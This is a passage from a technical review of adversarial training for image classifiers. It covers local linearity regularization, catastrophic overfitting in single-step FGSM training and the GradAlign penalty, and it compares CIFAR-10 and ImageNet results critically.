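(δᵀ∇ℓ(x))² ≤ δᵀGδ / p_y.

If the quadratic approximation with G were exact, the violation at δ would be ½δᵀGδ. Since the violation is at most γ, the variance would be at most 2γ. Allowing for an approximation error e(δ), the result is

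|δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2(γ + |e(δ)|) / p_y).

The reason is that a steep loss requires logits that change quickly, which add curvature to the cross-entropy. This also explains why γ is large for the digit classifier that FGSM drove to a 99% error rate, because its log loss is nonlinear even though its score is linear.

The argument is weakest at e(δ), which contains all of the network's own curvature. If the logits curve in a way that cancels the curvature of the softmax, the loss can be both linear and steep. In the one-input example, a two-class linear classifier with a loss of 0.2 and a slope of 3 would have a second derivative of about 41, so the case with c = 20 is possible only if the network's own curvature cancels about half of that. The argument requires this cancellation to be small, but the penalty does not ensure that it is.

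Even without any error, the bound is loose. For c = 40, where γ is 0.2 and the probability of the correct class is 0.82, it limits the linear term to 0.70, but the true value is 0.30. Because the bound scales with the square root of γ, cutting γ by a factor of 100 lowers it only tenfold.

The experiments partly agree with the theory. The table compares training with and without the gradient term, using an untargeted attack that pushes the image towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit.

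| Dataset and penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, γ only | 84.75% | 50.42% |
| CIFAR-10, γ and gradient term | 86.83% | 52.99% |
| ImageNet, γ only | 71.40% | 41.30% |
| ImageNet, γ and gradient term | 72.70% | 47.00% |

Penalizing γ alone gave real robustness on both datasets. Adding the gradient term improved robustness by a further 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on ImageNet, and also raised clean accuracy.

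Qin and colleagues do not explain why ImageNet benefited more, but the bound suggests a possible reason. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the network often gives the correct one a low probability. At p_y = 0.1, the limit on the gradient is about three times weaker than at p_y near 1. These ImageNet networks, trained at 4/255, also used only two search steps, which may have left larger violations undetected. No experiment has tested either explanation.

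### Training with one or two search steps

Another NeurIPS reviewer asked why minimizing an upper bound on the loss should be better than minimizing the adversarial loss directly, as PGD training does. It probably would not be if the search for adversarial examples were perfect, but when the search is weak, a network can lower its adversarial training loss by curving its loss surface, and LLR penalizes that curvature.

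Qin and colleagues tested this on a WideResNet-28-8, giving both methods the same number of steps per update, either one or two. For LLR they set μ to zero, which left only the γ term in the regularizer.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 1 step | 88.45% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, 2 steps | 76.63% | 0.00% |
| LLR, 1 step | 93.03% | 1.60% |
| LLR, 2 steps | 90.46% | 44.50% |

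The two-step LLR network had γ values on the test images comparable to those of a network adversarially trained with 20 steps. But one step was not enough for LLR either. The one-step LLR network had a smooth loss surface in a plot around one test image, yet its accuracy was close to zero, so a smooth plot around a single image is poor evidence of robustness.

### Results on CIFAR-10

For their main comparison, Qin and colleagues trained all the networks themselves, with softplus activations and similar learning-rate schedules. One baseline, TRADES, adds to the clean loss a penalty on how far the network's output can move from its clean output within the perturbation budget. The results below are for a WideResNet-40-8 with a budget of 8/255 and 15 search steps for LLR.

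| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Untargeted | Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

The last two attacks ran for 200 steps from 20 random starting points, which was a severe test for 2019. Adversarial training beat LLR under the weaker attacks but was 3 points behind under Multi-Targeted. On the smaller WideResNet-28-8, LLR reached 51.13% under Multi-Targeted, compared with 48.79% for adversarial training.

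LLR's lead over TRADES is less certain. TRADES has a setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness, and a reviewer noted that its clean accuracy in this comparison was 87–88%, while well-trained TRADES networks usually have 84–85%. This suggests that the setting used favored clean accuracy. Qin and colleagues also attacked the TRADES team's published WideResNet-34-10, which had 84.91% clean accuracy and 52.58% accuracy under the Multi-Targeted attack. LLR's best result is 0.23 points higher, on a different architecture, so their claim to match the state of the art on CIFAR-10 is fair.

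They also measured how far accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger. On the smaller network, LLR's accuracy fell 2.18 points, from 53.32% under the weakest attack in this comparison to 51.14% under the strongest. Adversarial training's fell 5.64 points, from 54.43% to 48.79%. They attribute LLR's smaller drop to its more linear loss, on which a weak attack already finds nearly the worst perturbation. They suggest that the adversarially trained network may have some gradient masking.

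Multi-Targeted can beat an untargeted attack even when every logit is linear, so its advantage can have causes other than masking. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one input and three classes. Moving the input to the right brings one wrong class closer to the correct one, but it cannot overtake it within the budget. Moving the input to the left lets the other wrong class overtake the correct one. An untargeted attack that starts to the right of the image keeps moving right and fails, so it succeeds half the time with one random start and 75% of the time with two. Multi-Targeted makes one attempt per wrong class and always succeeds.

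The TRADES results also undermine the link between linearity and a small drop in accuracy from the untargeted to the Multi-Targeted attack. The TRADES penalty does not measure the linearity of the loss, yet on the larger network accuracy fell by only 1.12 points with TRADES, compared with 2.14 for LLR and 5.47 for adversarial training.

### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues trained one ResNet-152 for each budget, with two search steps per update at 4/255 and ten at 16/255. They compared both with networks trained on 30-step attacks. One of the comparison networks, the denoising network, has extra layers meant to clean up the disturbance an attack causes inside it. The final column gives the share of images that an attack pushed into a randomly chosen wrong class, so lower is better.

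| Budget and training | Clean | Untargeted | Random-target success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255, adversarial | 69.20% | 39.70% | 0.50% |
| 4/255, denoising network | 69.70% | 38.90% | 0.40% |
| 4/255, LLR | 72.70% | 47.00% | 0.40% |
| 16/255, adversarial | 64.10% | 6.30% | 40.00% |
| 16/255, denoising network | 66.80% | 7.50% | 38.00% |
| 16/255, LLR | 51.20% | 6.10% | 43.80% |

At 4/255, LLR beat adversarial training by 7.3 points and had higher clean accuracy, with about a fifth of the training time. This is the best result in the paper, but the test was less thorough than the one on CIFAR-10. It used only 1,000 images, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.6 points, though the gap is too large to be sampling noise. Qin and colleagues also left out the Multi-Targeted attack, because looping over 1,000 classes could take several days even on 50 GPUs. On CIFAR-10 that attack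 lowered LLR's accuracy less than adversarial training's, so the ranking may well hold, but LLR's 47% is probably too high.

The baselines have improved since 2019. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used PGD-3 to train a Swin-B that reached about 56% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, though Swin-B is a newer architecture and theirs started from pretrained weights.

At 16/255, LLR's robust accuracy is about the same as that of adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is 13 points lower. Qin and colleagues suspect that the budget is too large, because perturbations of this size visibly change what an image shows. In one of their examples, the attack removed the curbs beside a bobsled and imprinted faint objects on the white background. An overly large budget could explain why every method does badly, but not why LLR's clean accuracy is lower than that of adversarial training.

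The training schedule may have contributed. Qin and colleagues write that they raised the budget from 0 to 16/255 over 90 epochs but trained for only 55. If both numbers are right, the budget had reached only about 10/255 when training ended, and the network was never trained on perturbations as large as those used to test it.

### A reimplementation with much weaker results

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) wrote their own version of LLR and compared it with other training methods, running each setting once. On CIFAR-10 they used a WideResNet-40-10 and a perturbation budget of 0.031, about 8/255. On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, they used a budget of 0.005, about 1.3 pixel levels.

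| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LLR | 91.44% | 22.05% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| Restricted ImageNet, LLR | 93.44% | 52.62% |
| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial | 90.33% | 82.25% |

LLR reached about half the robust accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and fell 30 points short of it on Restricted ImageNet. PGD-10 is a far weaker attack than the attacks Qin and colleagues used.

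The other measurements suggest that the penalty was too weak in these runs. The clean accuracy of 91.44% is 5 points above that of Qin and colleagues' best LLR network. Yang and colleagues also measured how much each network's output could change per unit of perturbation, and got 94.68 for the LLR network and 26.23 for the adversarially trained one. Even on the training images, the LLR network had only about 27% accuracy under PGD-10, while the adversarially trained one had about 93%. The LLR network therefore never became very robust on the images it was trained on, so the problem was not a failure to generalize robustness to new images.

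That suggests the problem was in the settings or the implementation more than in the idea of penalizing non-linearity. The learning rate was also ten times lower than in the original work, and the optimizer had no momentum. The result still matters to anyone choosing a method, because plain adversarial training worked under the same conditions. An independent team did not get close to LLR's published robustness, just as Ma and colleagues could not reproduce CURE's.

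## Why single-step adversarial training collapses

FGSM training needs only one attack step per update, while LLR needs at least two search steps. But FGSM training is prone to a failure that *Fast is better than free* named catastrophic overfitting in 2020. A network that has learned to resist multi-step attacks loses nearly all of that robustness within a single epoch. The loss function stops being locally linear at about the same time, so a penalty on non-linearity might prevent the collapse if the non-linearity causes it rather than only accompanying it.

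### The course of a collapse

In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a collapse while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Early in training, the average test loss under PGD was at most 5% above the loss under FGSM, so one FGSM step found nearly the worst perturbation. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

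Gradient alignment, the cosine between the input gradient at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy of it, fell from 0.95 (about 18 degrees apart) to 0.05 (about 87 degrees) within an epoch. After the collapse, the gradient at the image gave almost no information about the slopes elsewhere in the perturbation budget, and the perturbations that FGSM and PGD found no longer pointed in similar directions.

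The jump in FGSM accuracy is a clue to what went wrong. An FGSM image should have a higher loss than the original, but in a collapsed network its loss is often lower. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these images abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few appear before the collapse.

Teymourian and colleagues attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many sizes, including negative ones, which move against the gradient and should make the image easier to classify. For a network trained at a fixed budget such as 8/255, accuracy dropped sharply at steps of 2/255 and −6/255 but stayed high at −2/255 and 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. The network has learned to keep the loss low at the distance it trained on, but the loss rises and falls between the clean image and that distance.

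### How one filter can destroy linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, trained with FGSM at 10/255. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies to each patch of the image. After the collapse, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, which responds to the difference between a pixel and its neighbors. Its direction stayed the same until the end of training, but its weights and the weights leading out of it grew much larger than those of the other three. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse.

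A Laplace filter amplifies noise. The textbook version has a weight of 4 on the central pixel and −1 on each of its four neighbors, so its response to an evenly colored patch is zero. Independent random changes of up to ±ε in each pixel typically produce a response of 2.6ε, ten times the response of a filter that averages the same five pixels.

Noise changes the input gradient by changing which ReLUs are active. In a network with one filter, the gradient passes only through the patches where the ReLU is active. If all patches have equal outgoing weights, the alignment is the number of patches active both with and without noise, divided by the square root of the product of the clean and noisy counts. Suppose a Laplace filter is active on 2 of 100 patches in the clean image, and noise activates it on 48 more. The alignment is 2/√(2 × 50) = 0.2. For an ordinary filter that is active on 50 patches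 each time, 48 of them the same, it is 0.96. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw this pattern in their network, where the Laplace filter was inactive on most of the clean image and noise activated it on nearly half of the patches.

The same switching probably explains how such a network defeats FGSM. The gradient at the clean image does not pass through inactive units, so they don't affect the FGSM perturbation. The perturbation then activates them, and training can set their outgoing weights so that they lower the loss on the perturbed image.

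Networks do not start out in this state. A freshly initialized ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that random initialization gives a one-layer network an alignment of at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and patches. This helps explain why FGSM training works early on. They could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so although the Laplace filter shows that one filter can be enough, deep networks may fail differently.

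### FGSM with a random start

*Fast is better than free* revived FGSM training with a small change. For each image, the method does the following:

1. Draw a starting perturbation with every entry uniformly random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at this point and take a step of size α along its sign.
3. Clip the result back into the budget and train on the perturbed image.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, tested with a 50-step PGD attack restarted 10 times.

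| Training attack | Clean | PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image, α = 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation, α = 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Adding the random start made single-step training usable, where before it had failed completely. PGD-7 under the same training scheme was still 4.6 points ahead, so the claim in *Fast is better than free* that the single-step method is as effective as PGD training is too strong.

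Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained at perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 and found that plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. Adding a random start with step size α = 1.25ε extended this only to 9/255, and robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Stopping training before the collapse saves some robustness, but at 16/255 it gave 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training.

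Longer training also brings the collapse back. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a collapse after around 15,000 batches despite the random start.

On ImageNet, the random start may even do harm. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse in plain FGSM training at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs, but plain FGSM training did not. They could not repeat these runs with many random seeds, so the difference may be due to chance.

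### Shorter perturbations or more varied ones?

*Fast is better than free* attributes the benefit of the random start to more varied perturbations. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network trains only on the corners of the allowed perturbation set and overfits to them. A random start adds perturbations from the interior. A step of 2ε removes this variety because it moves every pixel to +ε or −ε from any starting value, and training with that step size did collapse.

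Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with PGD-10 but moving each final perturbation to a corner of the budget, so the network trained only on corners, as in plain FGSM. Averaged over five runs, its robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training and 0.00% for FGSM. Varied perturbations are therefore unnecessary when the attack takes many steps and finds a corner with high loss.

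They proposed instead that the random start helps by making perturbations shorter. To see this, take one pixel whose slope is positive. It starts at a random value between −ε and ε, moves up by α and stops at ε if it would go beyond. A share α/(2ε) of the starting values ends up clipped at ε, and the rest spread evenly between α − ε and ε. Averaging the square of the final change over both groups gives

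ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε).

A negative slope gives the same result. With d pixel values, the typical ℓ2 length of the perturbation is √d times the square root of this expression. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that the average length is at most this value, and their simulations show that the two are nearly equal for large d. The derivation assumes that the step's direction is independent of the pixel's starting value, which is exactly true only when the loss is linear.

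For the recommended α = 1.25ε, the expression equals (0.333 + 0.781 − 0.326)ε² = 0.789ε², and its square root is 0.888ε. At ε = 8/255, this is about 7.1/255 per pixel, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length, so it is about a fifth smaller than for plain FGSM. At α = 2ε, the expression equals ε², so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation.

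If the length of the perturbation is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should work as well as FGSM with a random start. With early stopping, it reached 45.35% robust accuracy without any randomness, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step.

Varying the perturbations may still help single-step training. Teymourian and colleagues argue that the danger comes from perturbations that are fixed in size, relatively large and limited in variety, and report that varying the size improves robustness. The two positions are compatible, since a shorter step and a varied step both make it harder for the network to learn a low loss at one distant point.

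### Lost features and hidden triggers

Newer explanations of the collapse focus on what the network learns. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, study features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They measure how similar the features behind the network's decisions on attacked images are between classes, adding up the positive cosine similarities over all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes.

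In PGD training, the score peaked at 25.6 and fell to 9.0 during robust overfitting, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. In single-step training, the score fell to 2.1 after the collapse. Wei and colleagues conclude that forgetting shared features is an underlying mechanism of catastrophic overfitting.

The evidence for this is a single training run examined at epoch 10, at its most robust point, and after the collapse, so it cannot show whether the features disappeared before the robustness did. Ordinary training also gives much lower scores than adversarial training, and a collapsed network, like an ordinarily trained one, has no robustness, so its low score could easily be a result of the collapse. PGD training also lost almost two-thirds of its score without collapsing.

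*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a hidden trigger. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about the label. A network that learns to use this information can classify FGSM images correctly without becoming robust. This would explain why FGSM accuracy can exceed clean accuracy.

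One experiment tested a loss term that pushes each perturbation away from the average perturbation for its class, to remove any pattern that the class's perturbations share. It used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, trained using FGSM with a random start and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training was 14.76% with the term and 0.00% without it. As written, the term depends on the network's weights only through the sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. An exact implementation would therefore leave the weight updates unchanged, so the improvement must come from details that the formula omits.

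Another result fits the trigger idea less well. In the collapsed network, the perturbations for different classes overlapped completely, but they should be separate if they contain patterns that identify each class. Zhao and colleagues respond that the trigger is a weak component of the perturbation.

Their repair experiments are more convincing. When a network collapsed, they fine-tuned all its weights on clean images for one epoch and then resumed FGSM training. All three runs stayed stable to the end, with 15.11% accuracy under AutoAttack, although Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return. They also found that collapsed networks contain weights far from the typical size in their layer, and that penalizing these outliers prevents the collapse.

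The same penalty helped with "unlearnable" images, which contain faint added patterns that a network learns instead of the content. With one pattern per class, each up to 4/255, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 17.50% to 86.71%. At 8/255 it reached only 46.57%, compared with 86.32% for adversarial training. These results give some support to the view that both failures involve learning from a perturbation. They are also consistent with lost linearity, because a route through the network that is active on the perturbed image but not the clean one is itself a non-linearity.

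### Weight drift that the training loss barely registers

In the single-author preprint *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) studies how the weights move during the collapse. Pan trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, saving both the current weights and their exponential moving average every 100 batches. The average has a decay of 0.9995 per update, so it mostly reflects about the last 2,000 batches. Before testing, Pan recomputed the batch normalization statistics on 4,096 training images, because an averaged network with outdated statistics performs no better than chance.

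The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 with three random seeds. The current weights changed abruptly between two neighboring checkpoints, only 100 batches apart:

| Current weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD-10 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44–46% throughout, and their cosine stayed between 0.75 and 0.83. With checkpoints every 25 batches, the whole drop in robustness took 75 batches.

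Pan also measured the cosine every 50 batches in a separate experiment with three seeds. PGD-10 accuracy fell only after the cosine had decayed from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches. After the decay, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while PGD-10 broke the network, a clear case of gradient masking. Statistics recorded once per epoch did not reliably predict the collapse.

The length of this warning is uncertain. Pan smoothed the curves, which can make a sudden drop look like a gradual one that starts earlier. In the run with checkpoints every 100 batches, the cosine was still 0.82 at the last healthy checkpoint, which is hard to reconcile with a decay that starts 200 batches before the collapse. Pan also notes that adding measurements changes the random numbers used in training, and therefore which runs collapse.

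In an interpolation test, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current weights at 12 checkpoints, six before the collapse and six after it. At each point, Pan computed a new training attack and measured the training loss and the accuracy under PGD-10. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along every path. On the paths after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value, mostly in the last 20–40% of the path.

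Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction along which the training loss is almost flat. Random noise in the updates causes the drift, and gradient descent barely corrects it because the gradient in that direction is close to zero. Averaging the weights over many steps cancels most of the drift.

Pan's use of label smoothing weakens this account. The smoothing of 0.4 replaces each correct label with a mixture of all ten classes. If the correct class receives a weight of 0.64 and every other class 0.04, the loss can never fall below 1.44, while guessing uniformly gives 2.30. A change of 7.5% is then about a sixth of that range, so the loss is less flat than the percentage suggests.

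The other problem concerns the cause of the drift. Pan's explanation of why the average stays robust assumes that the drift has no persistent bias. But Pan also states that in plain FGSM training, which the interpolation test examined, the drift is persistently biased and eventually pulls the average along. Random noise cannot cause this bias. The rise in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured suggests that the training objective may cause it.

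The drift also seems to be spread throughout the network. Pan took the parts of a collapsed network that held the top 20% of the weight change and reset them to their earlier values. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. In the one-layer network, by contrast, removing one filter largely restored linearity. Pan's result casts some doubt on the idea that a few outlying weights are responsible.

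Images failed at different times during the collapse. Of the 1,000 validation images Pan followed, those with a small lead for the correct class tended to fail first. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and images failed in a similar order in a separately trained network.

### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy uses the averaged weights as a backup. After every epoch, it measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images and, if accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value, replaces the current weights with their average. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and there can be at most five. Pan chose 8 points because healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5, while the first abnormal epoch of every collapse dipped by at least 9.6.

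The reset does not fix plain FGSM training. The two together gave 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as keeping the best averaged network. Pan therefore combined the reset with a stronger single-step method that penalizes differences between the logits of clean and attacked images. This method reaches about 50% when training does not collapse, but without the reset it collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10.

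The next table compares AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for Pan's full method, the best earlier fast method (LIET, which Pan co-developed) and PGD training with averaged weights. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| Pan's method with reset | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

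Pan took the comparison figures from the FastAT benchmark, which Pan co-wrote, and did not retrain those networks. The leads are small, and part of them could come from choosing the penalty weights by AutoAttack accuracy, which Pan's tuning sweeps report.

The reset had little effect on the results in the table. It never fired in the final runs on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so those results come from the underlying method. On CIFAR-10 it fired in one of four runs. Another seed collapsed to 7.57% without the reset and reached 50.40% with it enabled, but the reset never fired in that run, so the improvement must have come from chance differences between runs. The reset therefore rescued only one of the two runs.

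That one rescue looks real. A reset at a fixed epoch, without a measured trigger, brought the same seed to 49.99%. A threshold of 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch and left the network at 7.94%. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

### Cause, early sign or symptom

The collapse requires the loss function to become less linear, because accuracy under FGSM and PGD could not differ if the loss were exactly linear. Something else may still start the process, with the change in linearity only making it visible.

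In batch-level measurements, local linearity begins to decline slightly before robustness. In one FGSM run, Teymourian and colleagues found that gradient alignment and their own measure, PertAlign, both began to fall at batch 3775, while accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged only around batch 3825. PertAlign compares the gradient used to make the attack with the gradient at the attacked image, and both gradients are available during training with almost no extra computation. The 50-batch lead is short and may reflect the sensitivity of the measurements more than the order of events, because a cosine changes continuously, while accuracy changes only when an image crosses a decision boundary.

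Experiments that change linearity directly are better evidence that losing it causes the collapse. A shorter step, over which the loss is closer to linear, prevented the collapse at 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that FGSM training did not collapse when they added GradAlign, a penalty on misaligned gradients. If lost linearity were only a symptom, preventing it should not preserve robustness. But training can tolerate some decline in linearity. On ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, alignment declined gradually over many epochs without collapse, which agrees with Sivashankar's results for a simple network.

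The most plausible explanation is a feedback loop. Once the loss becomes slightly curved, FGSM finds weaker perturbations. Training on them does less to keep the loss locally linear, so the next perturbations are weaker still. Eventually the network trains on images that are hardly adversarial. This would explain why the collapse takes only a few dozen batches after many stable epochs, and why a reset one epoch too late fails.

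A loop of this kind should stop if training briefly uses a strong attack again. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* describes an experiment that switched plain FGSM training to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse occurred. The network collapsed and recovered several times and still became robust, without a random start.

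## The gradient alignment regularizer (GradAlign)

Andriushchenko and Flammarion designed GradAlign in 2020 to keep FGSM training stable. It raises gradient alignment, while FGSM training supplies the robustness.

### The penalty and one training step

Let η be random noise, with every entry drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The penalty for an image x is

Ω(x) = 1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)).

It is 0 when the two input gradients point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. The training objective is

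ℓ(x + δ) + λ · Ω(x), with δ = ε · sign(∇ℓ(x)).

The first term is plain FGSM training with a full step and no random start. One weight update goes as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient at x and use its signs to form the FGSM image x + δ.
2. Draw η and compute the input gradient at x + η.
3. Compute the cosine between the two gradients and the loss at x + δ.
4. Hold δ fixed, differentiate the whole objective with respect to the weights, and update them.

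The last step needs double backpropagation because the cosine contains two input gradients that depend on the weights. This makes training about three times slower than with FGSM.

The derivative of the cosine similarity between two vectors with respect to either vector is perpendicular to that vector. The penalty therefore acts to turn the gradients towards each other without directly shrinking them.

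In the earlier Laplace filter example, noise activated 48 extra patches and the alignment was 0.2. Reducing the outgoing weights on those patches to a tenth of their size would raise the alignment to 0.90, since the formula squares the weights. The update can change these weights because the penalty's derivative still acts on them, even though it ignores the switching of the ReLUs.

### Why the gradient's length drops out

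Suppose an image has two pixels, and the loss gradient is (3, 4) at the image and (4, 3) at the noisy copy. The cosine between the gradients is 24/25, so Ω is 0.04. The squared difference that CURE penalizes is 2, and the squared length that a gradient penalty uses is 25. If both gradients become ten times smaller, the squared difference falls to 0.02 and the squared length to 0.25, but Ω is still 0.04.

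GradAlign also allows some curvature that CURE would penalize. If the gradient grows from (3, 4) to (6, 8), CURE's term is 25 and Ω is zero. FGSM still finds the true worst case for such a loss as long as every pixel's slope keeps its sign throughout the budget, because the loss then keeps rising as each pixel moves in its FGSM direction.

GradAlign's drawback is that the loss can be steep even when its gradients are perfectly aligned. In a two-class linear classifier, every input gradient is a multiple of the same weight vector, so the alignment is 1 even for the digit classifier that misclassified 99% of FGSM examples. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined GradAlign with the clean loss instead of the FGSM loss, robustness did not improve significantly. CURE, however, reached 36.3% adversarial accuracy without training on adversarial images.

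They also added two older penalties to FGSM training and tuned the weight of each with a grid search. The table shows CIFAR-10 results averaged over five runs. PGD-50-10 is a 50-step PGD attack with 10 restarts.

| Penalty added to FGSM | 8/255: clean | 8/255: PGD-50-10 | 16/255: clean | 16/255: PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient length | 77.47% | 46.69% | 56.44% | 13.64% |
| CURE | 80.20% | 47.25% | 62.39% | 25.38% |
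| GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |

All three prevented the collapse at 8/255, and their robustness there was too similar to favor any of them. At 16/255 the gradient penalty became unstable, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points between runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say GradAlign did best there because it doesn't depend on gradient length. They may be right, but the CURE network had almost 4 points more clean accuracy, so part of the difference could come from the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

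### A random point in place of a search

LLR takes several gradient steps to find the point where the linear prediction is worst, whereas GradAlign uses one random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion justify this empirically. Across their experiments, gradient alignment rose and fell closely with the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, which directly measures whether FGSM still works but requires a multi-step attack to compute.

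A second-order approximation from Teymourian and colleagues shows what the random point measures. Moving from x to x + η changes the gradient from g to roughly g + Hη, where H is the input Hessian. Only the part of Hη perpendicular to g turns the gradient, so for small perturbations

Ω ≈ ½ · (‖perpendicular part of Hη‖ / ‖g‖)².

This makes a random point poor at detecting curvature along a single direction. The component of η along any one direction is typically about 0.58ε, while a perturbation chosen to match that direction can have a component of up to 55ε on CIFAR-10. Curvature spread over many directions is much easier to detect with a random point, and the collapse seems to produce plenty of it, since alignment at random points fell to 0.05. Replacing the random point with the FGSM point also did not substantially change the results.

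### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 15 on SVHN, with five random seeds per method and no early stopping. "Free" training, from Shafahi and colleagues, reuses each batch several times.

| CIFAR-10 training | 8/255: clean | 8/255: PGD-50-10 | 16/255: clean | 16/255: PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
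| FGSM with random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| Free | 77.92% | 45.90% | 48.10% | 0.00% |
| PGD-2 | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| PGD-10 | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

Up to 6/255, all the methods perform about equally. At 8/255, GradAlign closes half of the gap between the random start and PGD-10, but PGD-2 does slightly better without a penalty. The penalty matters at large budgets. At 16/255, every other single-step method ended with no robustness, and PGD-2 collapsed in some runs, which gave it a standard deviation of 14 points.

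GradAlign's clean accuracy at 8/255 is 3.3 points below that of FGSM with a random start and close to that of PGD-10. At 16/255 it is 14 points below that of FGSM with a random start, but the latter has no robustness at that radius.

Each robust accuracy was measured on 1,000 test images, so its sampling error is about 1.6 points. GradAlign's results at 8/255 varied by only 0.24 points between seeds, so the runs almost certainly used the same images. Comparisons between methods are therefore more reliable than the individual accuracies.

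Andriushchenko and Flammarion also claim that GradAlign outperforms LLR with two search steps, which reached 44.50% on a larger network under the Multi-Targeted attack. They assume that this attack is only about one point stronger than PGD with restarts. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, however, the accuracy of adversarially trained networks was more than 5 points lower under Multi-Targeted than under an untargeted attack. GradAlign loses about three points under AutoAttack, which removes its lead.

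The results on SVHN are weaker:

| SVHN training | 8/255: clean | 8/255: PGD-50-10 | 12/255: clean | 12/255: PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
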